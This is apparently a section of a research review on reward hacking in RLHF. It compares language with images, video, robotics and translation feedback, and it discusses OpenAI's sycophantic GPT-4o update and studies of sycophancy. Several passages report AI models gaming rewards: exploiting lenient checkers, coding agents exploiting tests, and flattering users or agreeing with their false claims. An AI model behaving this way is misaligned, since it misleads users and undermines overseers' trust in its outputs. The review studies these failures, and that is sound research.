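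*SHIFT* (2026) calls reward hacking especially severe in video because the outputs are so complex and the feedback so sparse. Kreutzer and colleagues similarly attributed the difficulty of language to its huge number of possible outputs. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows that one medium is more difficult than the other. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* notes that image generators typically receive a reward only at the last step. Chatbots also receive a score at the end of their reply.

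### Which failures match those in text

Several failures in these media have close counterparts in text:

| Failure | In text | In other media |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A surface feature grows with training | Longer answers | Saturated colours, a change of artistic style |
| A higher score goes with worse output | Over-optimised summaries | Attractive pictures that omit requested objects |
| A reward passes its tests but is unsafe to train on | Judges with similar benchmark scores but different results in training | A video reward that correlates with human ratings but favours frozen clips |
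| A confident but wrong answer wins approval | Invented evidence that convinced readers | A wrong path through a maze that satisfied an AI judge |

Other failures depend on the medium, such as lost motion in video or duplicated limbs and missing walls in images. In each case, though, the reward still overlooks part of the output. The training methods can differ too. Because pixel values vary continuously, some methods pass the reward's gradient directly back into the image generator, which is not normally possible with separate words. Hong and colleagues cite a suggestion that this makes reward hacking easier, but their own generator exploited its rewards without being trained this way.

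The clearest difference from text is that people could see the faults that the reward models missed. People easily noticed the missing motion in Li and colleagues' clips, and Hong and colleagues could spot distorted objects, so new human judgements could have corrected the rewards. In Wen and colleagues' experiments with text, the human judges approved more wrong answers after the model's training. However, the visual experiments mostly tested faults that anyone can see. A generated medical diagram with an artery in the wrong place could mislead most viewers even if it contained no text.

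## Experiments that separate language from the conditions around it

Experiments with image generators change the medium and keep most of a chatbot's training set-up. The opposite approach is to keep the text and change one feature of the set-up. Lambert provides a list of candidates in a table that compares standard reinforcement learning with RLHF for language models. In simplified form:

| | Standard reinforcement learning | RLHF for language models |
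| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | Random | A pretrained language model |
| Reward | A function that comes with the environment | A model fitted to preferences |
| What follows an action | A new situation that depends on the action | Usually an unrelated prompt from a dataset |
| One action | A single move | A whole reply |
| Timing of reward | Often at every step | Usually once per reply |
| Length of an episode | Many steps | Often one step |

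None of these differences concerns words or meaning. The second row separates RLHF from ordinary reinforcement learning and applies to robotics too, since Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots also learned from a fitted reward. The last four rows mostly describe one decision, to treat a reply as a single action with a single score. That decision doesn't suit every language task. Lambert notes that developers can model a conversation as a longer episode, and Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contrastive Preference Learning* that real conversations with chatbots have many steps.

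Language tasks also often have an enormous number of possible outputs and no known true reward, but the table leaves out both conditions.

### Large vocabularies

A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, while an Atari agent has at most 18 actions. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, suspected that this difference was a core reason why reinforcement learning is unstable on text. They tested the idea with NLPO, an algorithm that limits which tokens the model can choose. It keeps a slightly older copy of the policy and allows only the tokens to which the copy gives the highest probability, typically just enough of them to cover 90% of the total probability. Otherwise it works like PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual algorithm in early chatbot projects.

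In one task, GPT-2 continued film reviews, and an automatic classifier rewarded it for a positive tone. The researchers measured how natural the text was using perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text's words higher probability.

| Training | Positive tone (0 to 1) | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.49 | 32.2 |
| PPO | 0.60 | 33.8 |
| NLPO, tokens covering 90% | 0.61 | 33.8 |
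| NLPO, tokens covering 50% | 0.59 | 32.4 |
| PPO without the KL penalty | 0.84 | 41.9 |

Shortening the list made little difference in this task, while removing the KL penalty gave a much higher score and less natural text. NLPO beat PPO on all seven tasks in the study when both started from a model already trained on examples. But the researchers think this was mainly because the older copy kept the policy close to its own recent behaviour. That could also help with a vocabulary of 18, so the result doesn't show that a large vocabulary was the problem.

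The other six tasks are more informative because they all used the same pretrained model, T5, with the same vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The researchers classed only one of them as easy to hack, writing a sentence that contains a given set of words, but they also describe a second, turning part of a table into a sentence, as prone to hacking. T5 could barely do either task before training, so the KL penalty held the policy close to a bad starting model, and the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. Training T5 on examples first reduced this problem. The tasks also had different rewards, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but vocabulary size can't explain why only some of them went wrong.

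### A pretrained starting point

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Back to Basics* that a large vocabulary may matter less than its size suggests, because a pretrained model gives nearly all its probability to a few tokens at each step. If it gives 60% to one word and 30% to another, about nine samples in ten will be one of those two words, however large the vocabulary is.

PPO has several features designed for less stable training conditions. It clips updates that would change an action's probability too much, and it trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished output. These predictions make learning less noisy but can bias it. Ahmadian and colleagues removed these features one at a time while training models with 7 billion parameters on summaries and chat. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. Relying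 more heavily on the second network's predictions made the results worse.

They then tried REINFORCE, a simple algorithm from 1992 that treats the whole reply as one action. It makes a reply more likely if its score is above a baseline and less likely if below. A version called RLOO uses the average score of the other replies to the same prompt as the baseline for each reply. If four replies score 2, 4, 6 and 8, the best is 4 points above the average of the others, and the worst is 4 points below. RLOO needs no second network to predict rewards.

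| Algorithm | Summaries | Chat, Pythia model | Chat, Llama model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four replies | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

These are win rates against reference answers from the datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge. PPO may not have had a fair test in the last column. Its chat replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 61 for RLOO, which suggests something went wrong in training. The simpler methods also did better in the other two columns, so the broader finding doesn't depend on the last one.

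Ahmadian and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to use REINFORCE on text failed because the models started from random or weak policies. This is plausible, but they relied on comparisons with other people's experiments and didn't train the same model from a random start. They also didn't study over-optimisation, so their result concerns how easily a policy can raise its reward model score, not whether that score is right. An algorithm that raises the score more efficiently may also exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner.

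The two studies appear to disagree about the single-step setting, but Ramamurthy and colleagues' result probably reflects the strength of optimisation more than whether an action is a token or a whole reply. They obtained less natural text when they stopped discounting rewards, which they describe as equivalent to treating the whole output as one action. Perplexity under PPO rose from 33.8 to 41.0. But with their usual discount of 0.95 per token, a token 50 places before the end receives only about 8% of the final reward. Removing the discount therefore also strengthens optimisation for a higher score, and the score for positive tone did rise, from 0.60 to 0.65. Ahmadian and colleagues did not discount rewards for either PPO or REINFORCE, so the discount did not vary in their comparison.

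Developers can also pretrain robots. Hejna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms with image input on recorded behaviour, then adjusted them using preferences. They describe this as the procedure used for dialogue models. Their method learns the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. It matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning, and did better on five of six tasks when the preference data was denser. So the procedure used for dialogue models can also work on long sequences of movements. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether the problems seen in dialogue models also occur in robotics, and a method without a separate reward model is poorly suited to detecting some of them.

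### Reward models with a common ancestor

Starting from a pretrained model also affects the reward model. Researchers often train an ensemble of several reward models. They average the scores to reduce errors, and they treat disagreement as a sign that the models need more data. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement to choose which clips to show people, and this helped on about three quarters of their tasks.

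The second use failed on summaries in Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They built each member of their ensemble from the same pretrained language model, gave it a new random final layer, and trained it on a different random sample of the comparisons. They then repeatedly drew 16 pairs of summaries and requested the human label for the pair on which the members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen pairs.

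To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a reward model trained on all the data, so that they knew the right answer for every pair. The ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, meaning that its confidence roughly matched how often it was right. But disagreement among its members was only weakly related to actual error, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for three members and at most 0.36 for 42.

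They suspect that the members were too similar because they had the same pretrained ancestor. A simple calculation shows why that would matter. Suppose each model's error on an output is the sum of a part that all members share, with variance $s^2$, and an independent part with variance $p^2$. The error of the average of $n$ models then has variance

$$s^2 + \frac{p^2}{n}$$

If one model's total variance is 1, averaging five models reduces it to 0.2 when none of the variance is shared, but only to 0.84 when 80% is shared. Disagreement among the models also reveals only the independent part, so it does not expose an error they all make equally, such as overrating long summaries by the same amount.

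Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for training with a KL penalty. As an ensemble of reward models grows, performance approaches that of the true reward if the models' errors are unbiased, but reward hacking persists if the models share errors. They write about language models, but the averaging argument applies to any output.

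Gleave and Irving couldn't confirm their explanation because they had no ensemble with separately pretrained members. They also tested only summarisation, where randomly chosen comparisons may already be about as informative as any others. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

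On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on outputs that one of them had picked as the best of many. Reward models built from the same pretrained model as the one that picked these outputs tended to score them highly too, while those built from other pretrained models gave them clearly lower scores. With 16 outputs to choose from, two reward models built from different pretrained models picked different outputs as the best more than half the time.

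Reward models that were pretrained separately also made better ensembles. Summaries selected by a single reward model of the largest size beat those from the original policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models that shared a pretraining run, and to 90% with five that were pretrained separately. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A general language model used as the judge also favoured the ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

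This is unusually good evidence about a single condition, because the task, the preference data and the model design stayed the same. It shows that starting reward models from the same pretrained model causes some of their shared errors, but that separate pretraining doesn't remove most of the serious ones. After training with ensembles of separately pretrained reward models, about half of a chat assistant's replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, the reward models in the ensemble all scored the changed outputs higher.

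The members still had much in common, including their design, their source of pretraining text and their preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to show uncertainty about close decisions but not about outputs far from anything in their data, where all members may extend the same pattern. The reward models also favoured lists, which is puzzling because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so people's choices showed no obvious preference for them.

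Small reward networks trained from random weights learn only from the comparisons they are given. Their accidental errors therefore tend to differ, and averaging their outputs removes many of these errors, as in McKinney and colleagues' grid world. Pretrained models already represent features such as length and formatting, and are likely to use them in similar ways. But networks trained from scratch can also share errors. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, fast joint movements accompanied success throughout the data, so five such networks would probably all have learned to reward them.

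*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) confirms that the choice of pretrained model matters. It reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of language model, even when both were trained with the same source and amount of preference data. An ensemble that mixes families might therefore be more varied than one that changes only the random seed. In practice, developers tend to share one language model across the ensemble because using several is more expensive. For *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), researchers attached several small scoring networks to one frozen language model and used their disagreement to choose new comparisons. The scoring networks all receive the same representation of each reply, so none of them can detect a difference that the representation leaves out.

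Reward models outside language tasks can also share a pretrained base. Robot reward models such as Robometer now start from pretrained vision-language models, so ensembles of them could develop the same weakness.

### One method on robots and text

A more direct comparison would run the same method in both fields. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with a new loss for comparisons. The standard loss assumes the same relationship between reward gap and choice probability for every pair. The new one divides each pair's reward gap by its own scaling factor $\tau$:

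$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\tau}\right)$$

Training sets a large $\tau$ for pairs with a clear winner and a small one for close calls. When $\tau$ is larger, the rewards must be further apart to give the same probability, so clearer preferences produce larger gaps.

The new loss raised the true return on three simulated robots by 6%, 9% and 28%. It also raised the win rate over the starting model on two text tasks, summarization and chat. In a variant of the method tested on chat, the win rate rose from 53.4% to 56.0%.

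The robot experiments also showed the familiar problem that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. For a one-legged hopper trained with the standard loss, when the researchers chose the settings that led to the best policy, the reward model was 92.1% accurate and the policy earned 1,325 points. When they chose the settings with the most accurate reward model, accuracy rose to 93.2% but the return fell to 745. The new loss made this drop smaller but did not eliminate it. The new loss also helped when the researchers chose language models by preference accuracy, so accuracy was an unreliable guide in both robotics and language.

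Preference accuracy was about 85% to 93% on the robots and about 54% on chat, close to guessing, but this gap doesn't isolate the effect of language because the experiments also differed in other ways. A program labelled the robot clips using the true reward, while people with different standards labelled the chat replies. The robots' reward models were small networks trained from scratch on fresh clips. The chat system was a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters that learned directly from a fixed dataset, without a separate reward model. The final evaluation used the true return for the robots and judgments from Claude 2, another language model, for the chatbot.

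Any of these differences could account for much of the gap, so a pair of tests like this cannot show that preferences about text are harder to learn. A method that works in both fields is some evidence of a common problem, though it may help for different reasons.

### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics and code offer a better comparison with open-ended writing because the model still produces text. A program can compare a final answer with a known one or run unit tests on code. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of verifiable reward for images, such as checking that the outline a model draws around an object overlaps enough with the correct one.

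A verifiable reward removes the need for human judges, who can disagree, get tired or be persuaded by a confident tone, and for a reward model fitted to their choices. Wen and colleagues' control models also wrote text, but they were rewarded for correct answers and misled people far less often. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a "reliability cliff", a sharp drop in agreement with the truth when a program can no longer check the result.

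The reward can still be wrong. Suppose a programmer tests a sorting function on three lists. A program that stores the three correct outputs and returns nothing for any other list passes all three tests. The tests check those outputs exactly, but they don't measure whether the program can sort other lists, as the programmer wanted.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied realistic faults in programs that check mathematics, code and the commands that AI systems send to other software. The faults made the checkers accept whole groups of wrong answers. Search and simple reinforcement learning found these groups and produced outputs with high reward but low correctness. The tests were controlled and did not involve full-scale training of a language model, so they show that the faults can be exploited but not how often large training runs exploit them.

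*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) comes closer to ordinary training. The researchers used tasks with rules that a program could check exactly, then made seven weaker versions of the checker, each with a fault at one stage. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on the weaker checkers and scored every output with the exact one, which let them track the true reward throughout training. Training on one lenient checker produced a lower true reward than training on the exact checker in every replication, and the difference was statistically significant in most. The model exploited another lenient checker even more.

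The only flaw in these experiments was that the checker did not match the task perfectly. The true reward was known, and human error, taste and persuasion played no part in the failures. The experiments used text, but they resemble the games in which an agent exploits a frozen reward model.

An exact checker can have a different drawback. In the same study, rewards based only on the final outcome gave little guidance after a few steps. This can happen in RLOO because it compares each reply's score with the average score of the other replies to the same prompt. If all four replies are correct and score 1, or all four are wrong and score 0, there is no difference between the scores and the policy learns nothing from them.

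More capable models may also be better at finding faults in a reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work in which coding agents given impossible tasks often exploited the tests, and earlier evidence that a more capable policy can exploit a faulty reward more. So even without a human judge, the remaining errors don't become less important as models improve.

### Which tasks share which conditions

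The main conditions vary across five kinds of task roughly as follows. Individual projects differ.

| Task | Starting policy | Usual timing of the score | True reward | Usual source of reward | What the judge or checker may miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Pretrained | Once per reply | Unknown | Reward model fitted to preferences | Facts outside the reply, effects on later conversation |
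| Mathematics and code | Pretrained | Once per answer | Often known for the result | Automatic check | Bad reasoning, untested inputs |
| Images | Pretrained | Once per picture | Known for a few properties, such as spelling | Reward model fitted to preferences | Errors that need expert knowledge |
| Simulated games | Often random | Throughout play | Known to the researchers | Game score, or comparisons of clips | What happens before and after a clip |
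| Physical robots | Increasingly pretrained | During or after the task | Success is sometimes measurable | Demonstrations, success records or judgements of video | Depth, force, hidden objects |

Chat is more like image generation than like mathematics in everything except the medium. Chat and simulated games differ in every column, so comparing them is a poor way to find the effect of language, although researchers most often have this pair in mind. Physical robots have become more like chat as developers have adopted pretrained models, so a comparison between "language" and "robotics" from 2017 may not hold for a robot trained today.

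### The experiment that is still missing

No experiment described so far varies only the medium. One that did would need a task that people can judge either in words or in another form, and a true reward that is the same in both.

An experiment could use planning for a simulated household robot. The system could produce either a written plan in a restricted vocabulary or an animation of the robot carrying it out. A program would convert each plan into exactly one animation and back, so both versions would contain the same actions and have the same true reward. The same group of people would judge plans in one form or the other, with the same instructions and enough time to inspect everything. For each form, researchers would collect the same number of comparisons, fit reward models of the same size, and train policies with the same range of KL penalties.

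They would then vary other conditions in both forms:

- whether the policy starts from random weights or from pretraining
- whether judges see the whole plan or only part of it
- whether the reward model stays frozen or receives new comparisons
- whether the system may add a written argument for its plan.

Two forms and two settings for each condition give 32 combinations. Ten training runs for each combination would be feasible with small models, though human judgements would be expensive in the versions with continuing feedback. The researchers would record how often judges choose the truly better plan, how well the reward model predicts new choices, and how much true reward the policy loses after its peak.

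If written plans caused more trouble than animations even when judges saw everything and the system offered no argument, the medium itself would be the likely cause. If the difference appeared only when the system could argue, persuasion would be the better explanation, and adding an argument to the animation should cause similar trouble. Some of the tools for these experiments already exist. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* shows how to score every output exactly during training, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes how to add known loopholes to a task so that a program can detect each use.

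Pretraining would be the hardest condition to match. Existing models are trained on far more text than footage of household robots, so an off-the-shelf model would have an advantage with written plans. Researchers could instead pretrain small models on the same set of plans, with half of the models trained on the written versions and half on the animations. That would make the comparison fair, but the models would have learned nothing about how people argue or what they find convincing, so the arguments in the last condition would have to come from a separate, more capable language model.

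## What feedback from users of deployed systems shows

Companies that run translation services, chatbots and online shops receive far more feedback than any laboratory experiment could collect, and it comes from people who want something from the system. Kreutzer and colleagues complain that companies mostly use this feedback once, to decide whether to keep a system, although they could also train the next version on it. Their argument that language causes the difficulties is based on the reasons why training on this feedback is hard.

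### The argument that language is different

The argument concerns programs that turn one sequence of words into another, such as translators, summarisers, chatbots and tools that convert questions into database queries. A program that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 30,000 can produce $30{,}000^{100}$ different outputs, a number with 448 digits. Very few of these outputs make sense, and for a database question, only one query may return the right answer. A program that chose words at random would practically never produce anything for users to reward, so developers first train it on examples and then use feedback to improve it.

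Companies also don't want customers to see bad translations, so they show only the program's most probable output. The program never tries an alternative, so nobody finds out whether users would have preferred one. Companies can't safely let the program learn from each user as it runs either, because some users give malicious feedback. Kreutzer and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users taught it to post abuse. Companies usually store the feedback instead and later train a new version on ratings of the old version's outputs.

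Each user sees and rates only one output. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler learns what one machine paid but not what the others would have paid. The ratings are also noisy because quality has no single definition. A sentence has many good translations, and people judge them differently depending on context and taste.

### Learning from records of an older system

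Most of the recorded ratings concern outputs that the old system favoured. *Inverse propensity scoring* corrects for this by giving extra weight to outputs that the old system rarely showed. It estimates the average rating that a new policy $\pi$ would receive:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\,\frac{\pi(y_t|x_t)}{\mu(y_t|x_t)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of records, $\delta_t$ is the rating (from 0 to 1) of output $y_t$ for input $x_t$, and $\mu$ gives the probability that the old system would show that output.

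Suppose the old system translated a phrase as A 80% of the time and as B 20% of the time, and users gave A an average rating of 0.5 and B an average of 0.9. A new policy that chose A 20% of the time and B 80% would have a true average of 0.82. In 1,000 records from the old system, the 800 ratings of A each get a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the 200 ratings of B each get a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The weighted ratings add up to 100 + 720 = 820, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct average of 0.82.

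If the old system always chose A, the records contain no ratings of B. Each of the 1,000 ratings of A gets a weight of 0.2, and the estimate for the new policy drops to 0.1. The formula in effect treats B as rated zero, so training on it would always favour A. Showing B once in 1,000 times wouldn't help much, because that single rating would get a weight of 800 and one careless user would determine the result. Kreutzer and colleagues cite proofs that learning from records without exploration is impossible in general.

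Learning from these ratings can still sometimes work because inputs vary. A system that always translates a given title the same way uses different words in different titles. If users rate titles with one Spanish word for "lock" higher than titles with another, the new policy can learn which word to prefer. Researchers have therefore tried leaving out $\mu$ and multiplying each rating by the new policy's probability of producing that output.

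Another problem with this shortcut is that the total rises whenever the program makes any recorded output more likely, even one rated 0.1, because no rating is negative. Subtracting the average rating as a baseline, much as REINFORCE does, fixes this. Dividing the total by the sum of the probabilities also helps, because it produces a weighted average, which falls when a poor output gets more weight. With this second correction, researchers have trained a program on real human feedback about database queries without deliberate exploration.

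Developers can also train a model to predict ratings for outputs that nobody saw. Kreutzer and colleagues consider this promising and report simulations in which it greatly reduced the disadvantage of learning from old records. But this model is a reward model, so the risk returns that the policy will exploit the model's errors.

### The same problems in other services

Advertising, recommendation and image services face most of these difficulties too:

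| Difficulty | Advertising | Recommendation | Image generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huge number of outputs | Usually not, if the system picks from a fixed set of adverts | Yes, if order matters: ten videos out of 1,000 allow about 10³⁰ lists | Yes |
| No exploration | Avoidable, because an untested advert costs little | Avoidable, at some cost to users | Uncommon, because generators start from random noise |
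| Feedback only on what users saw | Yes | Yes | Yes, though some services show several pictures |
| No single definition of quality | Partly: a sale is clear, a click less so | Yes | Yes |

The number of possible 512 by 512 pixel images, with three colour values from 0 to 255 for each pixel, has about 1.9 million digits. Language may even have an advantage over images, because the same words recur in many outputs and feedback on one sentence can carry over to others.

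The lack of exploration is a business decision. Chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so they explore a little by giving different answers to people who ask the same question. A translation company could do the same if it accepted an occasional worse translation. Whether it should do so depends on how much harm a bad translation could cause, which is little in a shoe advert and a lot in a medicine leaflet.

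The interface determines how many outputs a user can judge. Google's music generator, for example, showed each user two clips. Quality is clear in some language tasks, since a database query either returns the right answer or doesn't.

So none of the four difficulties is specific to language, although translation combines them all. The list omits a better candidate for a language-specific difficulty. People who need a translation usually can't read the original, so the users who give feedback are often the least able to check the output. Someone who generates a medical diagram may also be unable to check it, but in translation this is the normal case.

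### Star ratings on eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) met these difficulties in practice when they tried to improve eBay's translations of product titles from English to Spanish. Visitors to a product page could hover over a title to see the original, and could then rate the translation from one to five stars. They gave 148,000 ratings to 69,412 titles, and half of the titles averaged five stars.

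Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same translations, and their average ratings had almost no correlation with the users' (−0.05). For example, users had given one star to a title for bean seeds that the experts rated 4.66. But the experts barely agreed with one another (kappa 0.12), so their ratings were a poor standard for judging the users'. Another three annotators then judged whether each of 2,000 user ratings was reasonable. They agreed much more often (kappa 0.45), but by majority vote they accepted only 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones.

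Nobody had told the users what the stars meant. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that some users rated the product, its photograph or their experience of buying it rather than the translation. The original texts were also often strings of keywords instead of sentences, which makes it hard to judge what a good translation would be.

The researchers trained a translation program in several ways and compared its output with reference translations using BLEU, an automatic score for shared words and phrases, where higher is better.

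| Training on eBay data | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| None | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Randomised ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Star ratings plus a reward model | 28.41 |
| All recorded translations treated as correct | 34.47 |
| Only five-star translations treated as correct | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size treated as correct | 34.16 |

The real ratings helped no more than random ones. The large improvements came from training the program on product titles, which were new to it, and choosing five-star translations made no significant difference.

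The reward model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with users' ratings. Training against it raised the predicted rating by about 1.5 points, from 53.9, but BLEU did not improve and a measure of translation errors got worse. The reward model greatly overrated translations with serious mistakes. This is small-scale reward hacking, and it began with ratings that contained almost no information about translation quality.

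Searches provided a better signal. When a customer typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, found matching products and translated their titles back into Spanish. Someone who searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) might click on a title in which the program had translated "lock" as "cerradura" instead of the customer's own word, "candado". Kreutzer and colleagues collected about 164,000 titles that customers had clicked on, and rewarded the program for each word in its translation that also appeared in the query.

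Before training, the program's titles matched 46% of the query words in a test set. Treating the clicked translations as correct raised this to 63%, and adding the word rewards raised it to 68%. The rewards improved BLEU only slightly, from 34.39 to 34.52. They therefore mainly increased the program's use of customers' own vocabulary, which the reward measured directly. The researchers still had to combine the rewards with imitation of the recorded translations because otherwise, they write, the program would have learned to produce only the query words.

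Search feedback worked better because it came from people trying to complete a task and applied to individual words. Neither reason has much to do with the medium. In the study of translated talks that compared ratings with pairwise judgements, students also used five-point ratings. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, a reward model trained on a few hundred of those ratings significantly improved a translation system. Both groups rated translations, so although the texts were different, this is good evidence that the conditions on eBay caused much of the trouble.

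### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Seven years later, OpenAI had a different problem with user ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Researchers call this tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways *sycophancy*.

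By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

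OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in more detail that the company had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards them.

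OpenAI released the GPT-4o update after automatic evaluations looked good and a small group of users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares versions with different groups of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but its checks before release did not test for it. It chose to trust the favourable results from users over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

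The A/B test had a control group, but its measures included thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences. If flattery raises approval in training, it also raises approval in such a test. Comparing a new version with a control group can show that it is more popular, but showing that it is better for users requires measuring something besides approval.

OpenAI's accounts also do not establish that the thumbs-up reward caused the sycophancy. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe a version of the update without that reward. Removing the whole update fixed the problem, which is strong evidence that the update caused it but does not separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the other changes. In the first account, OpenAI also describes thumbs-up ratings as an established part of how it trains its models, so how much weight it gave them may have mattered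 more than whether it used them.

### How strongly people reward agreement

OpenAI's explanation depends on people rewarding agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already looked for evidence that they do in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They began by showing that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. The assistants were more positive about a poem or argument if the user claimed to have written it. When a user questioned an answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

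The comparison had no control group, because all five assistants had learned from human feedback. The researchers therefore examined 15,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs directly. GPT-4 labelled how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

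Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of preference, although no single feature changed the chance that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful replies when the other features were equal. The data therefore favoured both truth and agreement, and a reward model had to learn how to weigh them when they conflicted.

To study such conflicts, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts that stated 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 preferred a persuasive reply that supported the misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs and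 couldn't look anything up. Some of their errors therefore probably came from being unable to tell which reply was right, as with Wen and colleagues' readers, rather than from a wish for flattery.

Selecting the best of several replies with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining or imitation of example replies had probably contributed. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of replies were still sycophantic when the reward model was used to select each one from 4,096 candidates. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

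Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with the user is often appropriate, for instance when the user is right. They used a language model to judge how strongly each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one.

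| Dataset | Judges | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's preference data | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preference was stronger when the user had a valid factual claim than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people don't generally prefer flattery. But a reward model might still learn to reward all agreement if most of the agreement in its data was deserved. Tien and colleagues' reward model learned to reward fast joint movements in the same way.

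A weak preference can also have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time before RLHF, and every agreeing reply scores 1 point more than every correction. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, the best policy agrees 40% of the time. If corrections score 1 point more instead, it agrees 8% of the time. A model that almost never agrees before RLHF changes very little in either case.

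The researchers then scored agreeing and correcting replies with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. This explains Sharma and colleagues' finding that the same training can make an assistant more sycophantic on some questions and less on others.

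The main theorem applies to any feature of any output. For example, if saturated colours are more common in high-scoring pictures than in others, optimisation produces more saturated colours. Language also lets users state their beliefs in the prompt, which gives the system something to agree with.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, because that person may believe the mistaken claim in the prompt. ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up are rating replies to their own prompts. The large gap for invalid claims on Chatbot Arena, where users write their own prompts, fits this, but the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions. A direct test would have the prompt's writer and an independent judge compare the same replies.

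### A controlled test with heart reactions

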